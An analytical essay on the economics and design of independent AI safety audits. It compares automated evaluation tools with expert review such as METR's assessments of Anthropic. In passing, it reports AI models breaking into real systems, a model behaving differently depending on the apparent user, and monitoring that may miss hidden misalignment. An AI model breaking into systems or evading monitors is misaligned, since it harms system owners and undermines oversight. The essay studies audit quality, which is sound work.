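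Insurers can also create demand for audits. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for harm from generative AI. A business whose ordinary policy contains such an exclusion has to buy separate cover for that harm, and the insurer selling it can ask for test results first. Unlike most people who rely on an audit, the insurer loses money if the report is wrong, so it has good reason to care about the audit's quality.

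Lawsuits also give developers a reason to buy outside audits, which are one way to show a court that they took reasonable care. Duball notes that Anthropic warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", and that OpenAI faces a class action over its models' break-in at Hugging Face. However, legal risk doesn't necessarily give developers a reason to choose a thorough audit.

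### Two developers under the same duty

Imagine two developers, Ash and Birch, which both have to get an independent outside assessment of whether their safety controls operate as intended.

Ash pays $50,000 for a narrow automated test. Over two days, the auditor's software sends the model several thousand dangerous requests and records how often the safety filter blocks them. Birch pays $1.25 million for a deep audit. Over six months, its auditors read internal logs, interview staff and try to get past the monitoring themselves. Both companies then announce, truthfully, that an independent auditor has assessed their controls.

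Suppose each developer has a 20% chance of a serious flaw in its controls. The narrow test would catch 10% of such flaws and the deep audit 60%. Birch's audit therefore has a 10% chance of finding a flaw that the narrow test would miss (20% × (60% − 10%)). Suppose also that an undetected flaw always causes harm, costing the developer $5 million and everyone else $45 million, and that fixing a detected flaw costs almost nothing.

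- **For the developer**, the deep audit is worth an extra 10% × $5 million = $500,000, but it costs an extra $1.2 million. Ash's choice is cheaper.
- **For everyone together**, the deep audit is worth an extra 10% × $50 million = $5 million, so Birch's choice is clearly better.

If customers and insurers could see the difference, they might reward Birch with more business or lower premiums. But if both developers can make the same announcement, a customer who doesn't know what each did to comply has no reason to pay Birch more. Someone at Birch will then question why the company spends 25 times as much as Ash to comply with the same rule.

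The $5 million loss is probably too low for a frontier developer, which could face lawsuits and lose customers after a serious incident. With these numbers, the deep audit pays for itself once the developer's own loss exceeds $12 million. If the fee were the only cost, many frontier developers should choose Birch's audit without a mandate.

However, a deep audit is also more likely to find a flaw that delays the release. Suppose any detected flaw causes a one-month delay, which costs the developer $20 million. Birch has a 12% chance of causing such a delay and Ash has a 2% chance, so the deep audit adds an expected $2 million in delay costs to its $1.2 million in extra fees. The developer's own loss would now have to exceed $32 million before the deep audit paid for itself. The auditor's report might also help someone suing the company later. A vague mandate can therefore give a developer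 a financial reason to choose the shallower audit, even when it could easily afford the better one.

New York City requires a limited audit of this kind, although for hiring software rather than frontier models. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, employers that use certain automated hiring tools need a yearly bias audit from an independent auditor. The city's rules define independence in some detail, but the minimum audit only compares how the tool selects or scores people by sex and by race or ethnicity. With the right data, an auditor could do most of this in a spreadsheet without examining how the tool works.

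The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a badly designed assessment system could do more to protect AI companies than people. For example, an insurer might have asked Ash hard questions about its controls before the mandate. Now Ash can hand over its report, and the insurer may stop asking. Regulators' reliance on credit ratings raised a similar problem in finance.

### Whether steady demand would produce better auditors

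Defenders of a loose mandate can reply that few people are qualified to do Birch's kind of audit yet, and that nobody will train more without steady work. A new auditor might spend $3 million on secure computers and a first team. If it makes a $300,000 profit on each audit, it needs ten audits to recover the money. That investment is risky when work depends on occasional invitations from developers.

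A mandate makes a newcomer's investment safer, but the amount of demand also matters. If the six signatories each bought one audit a year and the newcomer won two, it would break even in five years. If laws and customers raised the total to 30 audits a year and the newcomer won five, it would break even in two years. The accord alone probably creates too little demand to attract many new firms, but broader duties could create enough.

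Auditors would also learn from repeated work. Desai argues that assurance needs both technical evaluators, who understand how models behave, and assurance professionals, who know how to examine controls and evidence. Few organisations are good at both. Repeated work would give accountants a reason to hire machine-learning researchers, and give evaluators practice in reviewing company records. The signatories could tighten their standards as the supply of capable auditors grew. Requiring Birch's audit of everyone from the start might just produce long queues and hurried work.

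This is a good argument for not making the requirements too strict at first, but it depends on what the auditors practise. A firm that runs Ash's test 50 times will learn to run it faster and more cheaply, but it won't learn much about interviewing engineers or noticing that a log is incomplete, because nobody is paying it to do those things. Auditors' knowledge also goes out of date quickly. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that AI systems are changing faster than the methods for evaluating them.

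Steady demand will therefore probably bring in more auditors, but they will learn to do deep audits only if some buyers insist on them. Anthropic's decision to give METR employee-like access is encouraging because the accord did not require such thorough access. For developers that would rather follow Ash, a mandate could at least set the minimum access an auditor must have and require a public account of what the auditor examined. Accreditation and oversight of the auditors could also help. The public account alone would let an insurer tell Ash's two-day test from Birch's six-month audit and charge the two companies different premiums.

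## How automation makes routine evaluation cheap

Software does nearly all the work in a test like the one Ash bought. The forecast's first premise is that this automation will make routine tests cheap and interchangeable. Most are already cheap, except those in which AI agents work for hours. There is less evidence that buyers can substitute one supplier's results for another's.

### How an automated evaluation works

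Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a bank's customer-service agent will reveal one customer's account to another. An automated evaluation would go roughly like this:

1. The auditor writes or downloads a task set, such as 200 conversations in which a caller asks for somebody else's balance.
2. A program called a test harness sends each task to the agent, supplies the tools it needs, such as a mock account database, and records what happens.
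3. The model under test replies and uses the tools. Its behaviour varies from run to run, so the auditor may repeat each task.
4. A grader scores each conversation. An ordinary program can search for a leaked account number. If the question is vaguer, such as whether the agent misled the caller, a grader model reads the conversation and scores it against written criteria.
5. The software combines the results into an aggregate score. For example, the agent may have leaked data in 3% of conversations.
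6. The software produces a report with the score, the settings and the worst conversations. Ideally, a person reads some of them.

Inspect, open-source software that the UK's AISI released in May 2024, mainly automates the harness, the scoring and the record-keeping. It works with models from more than 20 providers. According to UK AISI's *Releasing AISI’s Engineering Playbook*, its companion collection, Inspect Evals, has over 200 ready-made evaluations, so an auditor may not have to write any tasks.

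Petri, which Anthropic released in October 2025, also automates the conversations, as Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* explains. The user supplies a short instruction, such as a paragraph describing a test of whether the target model will flatter someone in a manic episode. A tester model then invents that person, writes the target's background instructions and talks with the target for up to 30 turns. If the target pushes back, the tester can rewind the conversation and try something else. A grader model scores the result from 1 to 10 on up to 38 dimensions and cites the messages behind each score. Running all 170 or so standard instructions typically takes a few hours.

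Bloom, another tool from Anthropic, measures one behaviour in depth. The user describes the behaviour, and Bloom works out what would count as an example, invents scenarios, runs them and grades the results. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) report that they needed only a few days to develop tests of four behaviours, which they ran on 16 models.

Other open-source kits focus on attacks. Garak scans for known weaknesses and PyRIT runs attacks over several turns, according to a comparison in SimpleAudit's *Lightweight AI Safety Auditing Framework*. *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) reports that automated attacks succeeded more often than manual ones on most of the challenges, though people sometimes did better when a problem needed creativity.

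### How well grader models agree with people

To check Bloom's grader, Gupta and colleagues scored 40 transcripts by hand and had 11 models score the same ones. Claude Opus 4.1's scores matched the human scores most closely, with a rank correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean an identical ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 0.75.

The agreement is good, but 0.86 probably overstates it a little. It is the best of 11 results, and the researchers had refined the grading instructions by studying these two models' mistakes. With only 40 transcripts, the plausible range is also wide, roughly 0.75 to 0.92.

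Rank correlation also ignores a constant bias. Bloom's main result is the share of conversations that score 7 or more. If a grader scored every conversation two points higher than a person did, the ranking would be the same, but the person's 5s and 6s would count as failures. It helps that Opus 4.1 and the human graders agreed most consistently on very low and very high scores.

Gupta and colleagues also gave models ten odd behaviours through background instructions, which they hid from the tester and grader. Bloom could tell the altered model from the ordinary one in nine cases. In the tenth, self-promotion, the ordinary model promoted itself about as much as the altered one. However, for one behaviour, the gap between the altered and ordinary models was only about 1 point with GPT-5 as the tester, compared with about 6 points with other testers. Two auditors using Bloom with different testers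 could therefore reach quite different conclusions.

Meridian Labs' *Running Audits* warns that Petri's graders are not perfectly calibrated, and advises users to compare differences between runs rather than absolute scores. Such comparisons are fine for a developer checking whether a new version is worse than the last one, but less helpful for certification, where somebody has to decide whether a score of 4 is a pass.

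People also still have to look for tests that went wrong, and this checking can cost more than the computing. Meridian Labs' *Interpreting Results* tells users to check first whether the tester set up a coherent scenario and whether the target noticed that it was in a test. If either looks doubtful, users should open the transcript and check manually.

### The cost of testing one more system

Let F be the fixed cost of preparing a test and c the cost of applying it to one system. Then:

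Total cost for n systems = F + cn

Average cost per system = F/n + c

Suppose a human red team, a group of people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, spends 100 hours planning and then 400 hours on each system. The Decoder reports that METR assumed a rate of $150 an hour when it estimated the cost of expert work on an AI programming project. At that rate, the planning cost F is $15,000 and the cost per system c is $60,000.

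Suppose an automated suite takes 2,000 hours to build and validate, so F is $300,000. Each test uses $600 of computing and produces 362 transcripts, the number per model in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026). A person reviews a tenth of the transcripts for ten minutes each, which adds about six hours, or $900, and brings c to $1,500.

| Systems tested | Human red team: total | Human red team: per system | Automated suite: total | Automated suite: per system |
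| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $75,000 | $75,000 | $301,500 | $301,500 |
| 10 | $615,000 | $61,500 | $315,000 | $31,500 |
| 1,000 | $60,015,000 | $60,015 | $1,800,000 | $1,800 |

The suite becomes cheaper from the fifth system onwards, and at 1,000 systems it costs 3% as much. If a person read all 362 transcripts, c would rise to about $9,650, still far below $60,000. The two methods don't find exactly the same problems, so this compares their costs, not their value. But *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) notes that the expense of human work limits the number and variety of tests people can run, so the cheaper method can also test more widely.

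Automation's cost advantage depends heavily on volume. Tests become less useful as models improve, and METR has to keep building longer tasks, so the owner of a test suite has to pay the fixed cost repeatedly. Suppose a suite lasts one year. If its owner tests one model from each of the six companies that signed the White House accord, the average cost is $51,500 per round, not much less than the human team's $62,500. If the owner instead runs 2,000 rounds for business-agent suppliers who retest every quarter, the average is $1,650. Custom tests of frontier models should therefore remain much more expensive than tests of ordinary business products.

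An auditor can also avoid much of the fixed cost by using somebody else's free suite, such as Inspect, Petri or Bloom. In *AutoRISE* (2026), developing a set of automated attacks cost only about $116, and each further model cost $1 to $3. If an auditor in the example could set up a free suite for $15,000, testing the first system would cost $16,500 instead of the human team's $75,000.

Free code removes only part of the fixed cost. UK AISI points out that serious evaluation also needs secure places to run untrusted code, a way to track calls to model providers, and enough computing power. Most teams build this infrastructure from scratch, and AISI published its own methods in June 2026 to spare others the work.

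Someone still has to pay for the free tools. Competition pushes the price towards c ($1,500 in the example), and at that price a company that spent $300,000 on its own suite would never get its money back. Cheap testing therefore depends partly on governments, donors and AI developers that can fund tools without recovering the cost from auditors.

### What published tests cost to run

The published costs of AI evaluations vary widely. Ndzomga (2026), in *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, collected cost data from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, run by a group at Princeton, and found that testing one agent on a selection of its benchmarks cost a median of about $800. *EarlyEval* (2026) reports costs for coding agents of several hundred dollars to more than $2,200 for one pass of a benchmark. Specialised tests can be cheaper, as *BABA-Bench* (2026) shows for agents that act on behalf of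 patients. Costs are much higher for the research tasks in *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) and the three-hour agent tasks that Li, Li and colleagues (2026) gave to 15 models in *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0*.

| Benchmark | What one evaluation covers | Running cost | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TAU-bench Airline | 50 customer-service tasks | Median $22, maximum $180 | Ndzomga |
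| GAIA | 165 general assistance tasks | Median $140, maximum $2,829 | Ndzomga |
| BABA-Bench | 47 simulated cases, three times each | About $202 for DeepSeek V4 Pro | *BABA-Bench* |
| PaperBench | Replicating 20 machine-learning papers | About $9,500 | *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* |
| Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 77 tasks of up to three hours | $285 to $30,581, depending on the model | Li and colleagues |

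The $30,581 was for GPT-6 Astra, which also had the best results. An auditor who must test that model can't save money by choosing a cheaper one. Between 83% and 99% of the spending on each model went to tasks it never solved, because a stuck agent tends to keep working until time runs out, and each new step resends a longer history. These estimates use public list prices with no discount for repeated text, so a developer testing its own model would probably pay much less.

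Even $30,581 is only about a tenth of Brundage and colleagues' lowest estimate for an AAL-1 audit. But a single run can overstate how reliably a system performs. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* cites a case in which performance dropped from 60% on a single run to 25% when measured by consistency over eight runs. Eight runs of the long agent test on GPT-6 Astra would cost about $245,000.

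Auditors can also run fewer tasks. On tests where models answer fixed questions, researchers have cut the computing by a factor of 100 to 200 and kept nearly the same ranking of models. Ndzomga could remove only 44% to 70% of the tasks from agent tests. The shorter tests still ranked agents well, but they were much worse at predicting the agents' scores. A ranking may be enough for a company choosing between two agents, but an auditor needs the score to check whether a model has crossed a danger threshold.

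Evaluators can also save money by limiting how much computing an agent can use. However, UK AISI found that raising such limits changes the measured capability, so a test with a low limit could make a dangerous model look safe. The first premise is therefore only partly true for long agent tests. Software does the work, but each additional test can still cost thousands of dollars.

### What cheap tests make possible

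A three-person start-up that sells a scheduling agent to clinics will not spend $75,000 on a human red team. Without a cheap automated test, it would probably have no outside test. Even a shallow test can catch obvious failures, such as an agent that gives patients' details to anyone who asks, and the start-up can fix them before a clinic buys the product.

Cheap tests also make frequent retesting possible. An agent's behaviour can change whenever its supplier updates the model, the background instructions or the tools, so an earlier report may no longer describe the current product. With a free test suite and the costs in the example, $75,000 would buy one human red-team exercise or about 50 automated tests, nearly one a week for a year. Grader models are well suited to retesting because the supplier mostly needs to know whether the new version scores worse than the old one.

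Frontier developers already test this way to some extent. Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the UK's AISI has made it a major part of its tests for sabotage of AI research. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2026) reports that the Princeton group's software cut its evaluation time from weeks to hours.

The gains are smaller for outsiders checking what frontier agents can do. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* argues that academics, safety institutes and journalists now run out of money before they reach technical limits. Staff time is also short. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says METR may skip some new models because of limited capacity.

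### The precedent of SOC 2

SOC 2 security examinations are already partly automated. To judge whether a company's controls work, an auditor needs evidence such as system logs, access reviews and incident records. Vendors such as Vanta and Drata sell software that collects much of this evidence automatically. A separate accounting firm is then supposed to examine it and sign the report.

Compliance Hub reports that Vanta sells an express SOC 2 package for around $5,000, and describes a race to the bottom on price and speed. Revenue suggests that many companies are buying. Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* puts Drata's annual recurring revenue at $98 million in January 2025, and Vanta's at about $220 million when it raised money that year. These figures include other compliance products, so they are only a rough guide to the number of SOC 2 reports.

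The evidence on quality is much weaker, and most of it concerns Delve, a start-up that had raised $32 million at a $300 million valuation and promised SOC 2 reports in days instead of months. That promise should have made buyers suspicious, because an auditor testing how controls work over time typically looks at a period of six to twelve months, and collecting the logs faster doesn't shorten that period.

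On 19 March 2026, an anonymous writer alleged in *Delve* that the company Delve fabricated evidence and generated auditors' conclusions for firms that rubber-stamped the reports (DeepDelver, 2026). According to WeMoral's *Delve sold fake compliance then called the whistleblower a hacker*, 493 of 494 leaked reports were nearly identical, down to the same typing error.

Delve denied the allegations. Inc. reports that Delve attributed the similarities to standard industry templates. Delve also said that independent auditors sign the audit reports and that it had never signed one. The start-up incubator Y Combinator cut ties with Delve, several customers announced they were moving to rivals, and a class action followed. Reportedly, no court or regulator has ruled on the allegations, so they remain unproven.

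The template defence is reasonable for layout, since reports against the same standard should look alike, as should reports on two AI models tested with the same suite. Identical findings about hundreds of different companies would be much harder to explain.

One scandal can't show that automated SOC 2 work is worse on average. Oliver, in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam*, argues that SOC 2 had become a "checkbox exercise", and Chio (2026), in *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How*, makes a related complaint about the gap between the document and the supplier's actual security. Both pieces are opinion, and neither compares automated examinations with traditional ones. But if the allegations are true, the case shows that hundreds of reports could circulate before anybody outside noticed that they were nearly the same. Customers had little reason to compare suppliers' reports,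 because they mostly needed to see that each supplier had one.

Outsiders can rerun many AI tests, whereas a reader of a SOC 2 report can't inspect the company's logs. But AI evaluation also automates more of the work, because a grader model makes the first judgement, while SOC 2 software only gathers evidence for an accountant to judge.

### Many testers on a few platforms

In practice, outsiders seldom repeat AI tests. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one party had reported a result, and 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to reproduce them. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their scores differed by more than the study's 5% threshold about half the time. Buyers should therefore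 not treat two suppliers' scores as interchangeable yet, even if the tests have the same name.

Common software could fix much of this by standardising the settings, but it could also leave many evaluators dependent on the same platform. Suppose ten evaluators share the work equally, with eight using one platform and two using another. The HHI is 1,000 when counted by evaluator, well below the American threshold for a highly concentrated market, but 6,800 when counted by platform, far above it.

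Several AI evaluation organisations already rely on the same framework, Inspect. Apollo Research gave up its own testing framework after a three-month trial of Inspect, and METR built its evaluation platform on it. Inspect Evals, the shared collection of tests, lists the UK and US government institutes and METR among its users. Petri also runs on Inspect, and Anthropic has handed its development to the non-profit Meridian Labs, whose founder, JJ Allaire, created Inspect. The stated aim was to keep Petri independent of any AI company, which is sensible, but the move also puts more of the field's basic tools in one place.

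Inspect's owners can't exploit this position as an ordinary monopolist could, because the code is open. If they neglected it or tried to charge too much, users could copy it and carry on. The drawbacks of depending on Inspect are more mundane. In *Apollo is adopting Inspect*, Apollo Research expected slower delivery of new features and a worse fit with its needs than it would get from a framework it controlled. Evaluators that use the same grader models may also make the same grading errors.

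A closed platform would have more power over its users. Its owner could raise prices once auditors had built their work around it, and an AI developer could buy the company. SOC 2 automation is closer to this model. Vanta's revenue was more than twice Drata's and about 24 times that of Oneleet, a smaller rival, according to Sacra's figures from various dates in 2025. The market's HHI would be about 5,400 if those were the only three firms, but about 1,400 if many tiny firms held half the market, so the figures don't settle how concentrated it is. Sacra does expect the Delve scandal to help established companies such as Vanta, as customers become warier of cheap, fast reports from newcomers.

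The owner of a compliance platform can also influence which auditor a customer uses. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes allegations that Delve routed its customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper checks. If an AI testing platform could direct customers to auditors, auditors would have to stay on good terms with its owner to keep getting work, even in a market with hundreds of auditors.

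## What automated tests leave to expert auditors

The forecast's second premise is that some assurance cannot be standardised, so it still needs expert judgement. Automated suites currently leave two jobs to experts: writing new tests when models outgrow the old ones, and judging risk from both scores and company records. METR's recent work at Anthropic supports the premise for frontier models today, but AI is getting better at parts of both jobs.

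### Why tests wear out

If two models both get 99 questions right out of 100, the test says little about which is better. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, describe this problem with a simple model. They write a system's score as:

s = q + ξ + ε/B

Here q is the system's true quality, ξ is systematic bias, ε is random noise and B is the test's validity. Doubling the validity halves the random error but doesn't change the bias, so if a developer has trained its model to do well on one kind of question, adding more of those questions won't correct the score.

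A test's validity is the weighted sum of what its questions, or items, contribute. Each item contributes:

φ(θ − c)(1 − z)

The item's difficulty is θ, and the capability of the best current models is c. Exposure, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the item has become, for example because it appeared in training data. The function φ is highest when θ equals c. An item is therefore most informative when it is about as hard as the best models can manage and they haven't seen it before.

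Suppose a test has three equally weighted items with difficulties of 30, 50 and 70. Suppose also that φ is 1 when difficulty matches capability and falls steadily to 0 at a gap of 40 points, and that the noise ε is typically 5 points.

| Model capability (c) | Easy item (θ = 30, z = 0.5) | Medium item (θ = 50, z = 0.2) | Hard item (θ = 70, z = 0) | Validity (B) | Typical random error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
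| 30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.90 | 5.6 points |
| 50 | 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 1.55 | 3.2 points |
| 70 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.40 | 3.6 points |
| 90 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 10 points |

The test gets better at first, as the hard item becomes solvable, and then gets much worse. At a capability of 90, all the remaining information comes from the hard item. If that item leaked and its exposure rose to 0.8, validity would drop to 0.1 and the typical error would be 50 points.

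Esposito and Zhang recommend keeping the test questions in current use secret while publishing how the test's owner writes them, chooses experts and checks for leaks. This is sensible, but outsiders can't rerun a secret test, so they have to trust whoever holds the questions. A score that anyone could once check becomes more like a credence good, whose quality buyers can't verify even after buying it.

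The model is about telling the best systems apart, which many buyers don't need to do. A clinic, for example, wants to know whether a scheduling agent gives away patients' details. That requirement doesn't get harder to meet as AI systems improve, and a question that every good agent answers correctly can still identify a bad one. Routine tests of business products should therefore stay useful for longer, provided suppliers don't train their agents to pass them.

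Tests for dangerous abilities become less useful as models improve. While a model fails an easy hacking test, its developer can plausibly say that it is below the danger threshold. Once the model passes, the test no longer supports that claim, and somebody has to write a harder test or make the case on other grounds.

### Do hard questions keep getting costlier?

Esposito and Zhang assume that the cost of writing a test question rises ever faster with its difficulty. For example, raising the difficulty from 50 to 60 might add $100, and raising it from 60 to 70 might add another $200. They reason that the writer has to know the subject deeply, understand how AI models fail, and design a question with a defensible answer. Few people can do all three, and hiring thousands of weaker writers mostly produces more easy and medium questions.

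Pay data from micro1, a company that recruits experts for AI training and evaluation work, cover over 1,000 professionals in law, medicine, engineering and finance. They earned on average about 15% to 25% more per hour for this work than in their main jobs. The premium was about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, after adjusting for field, credentials and experience.

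This is decent evidence that harder work pays more, but it doesn't show that costs rise ever faster. Showing that would require data on the cost of test items at several levels of difficulty, ideally over several years. The premium is also modest. If an expert's main job pays $100 an hour, an extra 28 percentage points adds $28 an hour, which an auditor could easily afford. Costs would rise much more only if harder items took many more hours to write. The tasks also included training work, and micro1 benefits when customers believe that expert judgement is scarce.

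Some hard tests may not need a brilliant author. A tester can ask a model to make a large program run twice as fast without breaking it, and software can check the result even if the tester couldn't have done the work. AI models can also help draft questions. It is much harder to check automatically whether a model has manipulated someone or has a secret aim, so the assumption that costs will rise is more plausible for those tests.

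### A score can depend on who seems to be asking

Even a new and difficult test can mislead if the model behaves differently outside it. *User awareness in frontier models* (Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues, August 2026) reports a joint study with Transluce of how models respond to different users. The researchers gave Claude 280 user identities through the email address and notes that its coding tool, Claude Code, supplies. The identities were split equally among well-known AI figures, invented people with the same employers, celebrities from outside AI, and ordinary Americans.

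The researchers ran 100 items for each identity in each test setup. Claude predicted its own behaviour in ethical dilemmas, estimated its chance of solving hard problems, graded answers, and responded to borderline harmful requests. The right response didn't directly depend on who was asking.

The average effects were small. With well-known AI figures, Claude was 1.4 percentage points less confident that it would act as it had said, and its grades were 0.11 points lower out of 10. Some individual effects were much larger. When the user appeared to be Amanda Askell, who leads Claude's character training, Claude's confidence fell by 5 points and it treated borderline requests as suspicious 7.3 points less often. It treated them as suspicious 14 points more often when the user appeared to be the linguist Emily Bender.

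The researchers then compared Askell with ordinary users on 24 models from six families. Twenty-two models reported lower confidence with Askell, and the difference was statistically significant for 16. The researchers had chosen her for her large effect on Claude, so she was a favourable case. When they tested all 280 identities on another model, GLM-5.2, Askell produced the 45th-largest shift.

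An average shift of 0.11 points would rarely change a test's verdict. But a test suite of invented customers could miss a larger shift that occurs only with certain real people, and reading the model's reasoning might not reveal it. The user's identity appeared in under 2% of the reasoning from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4, even though their behaviour changed significantly. UK AISI similarly warns that narrow or synthetic questions can misrepresent how models behave in real use.

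In Esposito and Zhang's equation, these errors belong in ξ, so running more of the same questions won't remove them. The expert's contribution is to think of a variable that might matter, such as the user's identity. Software can then test 280 identities cheaply.

### What METR's reviewers added

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses eight claims to make its case on misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developer did not intend. The claims include that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities and very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Test scores are part of the evidence, but no test suite can directly score claims like these.

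In October, three METR staff assessed that case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight, unlike the six-month audit that Birch bought. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review, but it redacted nothing, and the reviewers say they kept all their conclusions.

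Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July 2026. But they based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so their reasoning gives less reassurance as models become more capable.

The reviewers also called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. This is a serious criticism because a reassuring result is weak evidence if flawed models often get one too. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden flaw, and that the developer's methods give a reassuring result for 95% of sound models. If they also give one for 80% of flawed models, a reassuring result lowers the chance of a flaw only to about 8.6%. If they give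 one for just 5% of flawed models, the chance drops to about 0.6%. The developer's result is the same in both cases, so an expert has to judge which case is closer to the truth.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version. These led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. A reader of the public report could have agreed with the overall conclusion while trusting the monitoring too much.

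METR's next assessment, of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, had much better access. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR used the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. It held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment apart from free tokens. At the $150 an hour used earlier, the roughly 1,100 hours of work on this one subject would be worth $165,000.

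METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. The main index gave an estimate of 1.9 times, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Using models from all developers gave 1.4. Software could calculate all these figures, but someone had to decide how much weight to give each.

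Here too, the private evidence was less reassuring than the public version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic had publicly said AI was not yet speeding up its research by a factor of 2. The private report put the central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

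Outsiders can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That may well be a good reason, but the redactions leave readers depending on METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

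Some of METR's work doesn't require rare skill. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it found that the company had counted one missing survey answer as a "no". Anyone with the raw answers could have caught that. But METR also judged the survey too small and too crudely worded to show much about risk. It accepted Anthropic's conclusion only because of other evidence, including METR's own tests.

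Cheap tests can create more work for experts, who then have more scores to interpret and more reason to ask which ones the developer left out. Before the release of Claude Mythos 5.1, for example, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including a questionnaire, an interview and scores on 212 benchmarks.

Auditors need some of this judgement only because the field is young. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, points out that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. She worries that safety standards can't develop if everyone has to rely on opaque judgement. If researchers settle on good methods, part of what METR does by judgement today could become routine.

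### Could AI do the experts' work?

The second premise would be much weaker if AI could also do the experts' work. AI already does some of that work better than people when the research has a measurable goal. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) describes eight open-ended AI research tasks in which a model chose experiments and drew conclusions from the results. A separate coding agent, the same for every model, ran the experiments. The models were compared with the best human attempt at each task, and 24 experts took part, at least two per task.

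The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts, needing less than half as much experimental computing to reach the same score. Each of its runs cost about a thirtieth as much as theirs. Because there were only eight tasks, the plausible range for the efficiency figure is wide, from 1.15 to 4.37, but the whole range is above human level.

This is close to how an expert evaluator works when a model might be hiding an ability, running an experiment, looking at the result and deciding what to try next. The models' efficiency on this measure has doubled about every three months since December 2025, a rate that would increase it 16-fold in a year. But their final scores have doubled only every 14.6 months, which would be a 1.8-fold increase in a year. The first trend would soon make human experimenters look very expensive, while the second would give auditors more time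 to adapt.

AI models seem to be worse at judging research without a measurable goal. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to choose the better of two AI safety research proposals. Claude Fable 5 agreed with experienced researchers' preferences on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers and 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, Fable 5's true rate could plausibly be from 50% to 70%. Anthropic has since released a stronger model, so the gap may already be smaller.

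Results from automated auditing are mixed. Bloom identified nearly all the altered models in its trial, but a person had first specified which behaviour to measure. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a harder search. The company used AI agents to search about 141,000 test transcripts for cases where Claude had broken into real systems, and found three incidents. The agents missed a set of transcripts in which Claude also had internet access. Staff noticed these in August while assembling files for METR, and found a fourth incident among them.

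Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that were flagged. It found no further cases as serious. At ten minutes per transcript, a person would need more than 750 working years to review the flagged transcripts, which makes the task impractical for a human team. The original mistake was about where to look, and an outside audit helped to expose it before METR had received the files.

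Anthropic's risk report includes a section in which Claude reviews the company's risk assessment. Claude may well notice gaps that the human authors missed, but its approval gives little reassurance to a reader who worries that Claude is misaligned.

The evidence is too thin for a confident forecast, but AI will probably take over most of the reading and experimenting in an audit before it takes over deciding what to examine. Automating the reading and experimenting would remove many of the hours that make a deep audit expensive.

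### What stays scarce if judgement is cheap

Suppose an AI auditor could do Birch's audit equally well for a tenth of the price. The smallest potential loss that would justify the deep audit would fall only from $32 million to about $21 million, because most of the extra cost comes from delayed releases. A developer could therefore still prefer Ash's test even if expert judgement were nearly free.

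The auditor would also still need the company's permission to see inside it. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has no authority over Anthropic that the company can't revoke. The same is true of any auditor who relies on voluntary access, however skilled.

AI could make permission easier to get, though. A human auditor can't forget a valuable secret, but a developer could run an AI auditor on its own computers, release only the conclusions and then delete everything the auditor had learned. Anthropic's reason for redacting METR's evidence would then matter less. But outsiders would need to know that the developer had not altered the auditor or left out important files. The missed transcripts show that a company can leave files out by accident. Somebody the public trusts would have to check the set-up, which is a smaller job than a full audit but still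 requires access.

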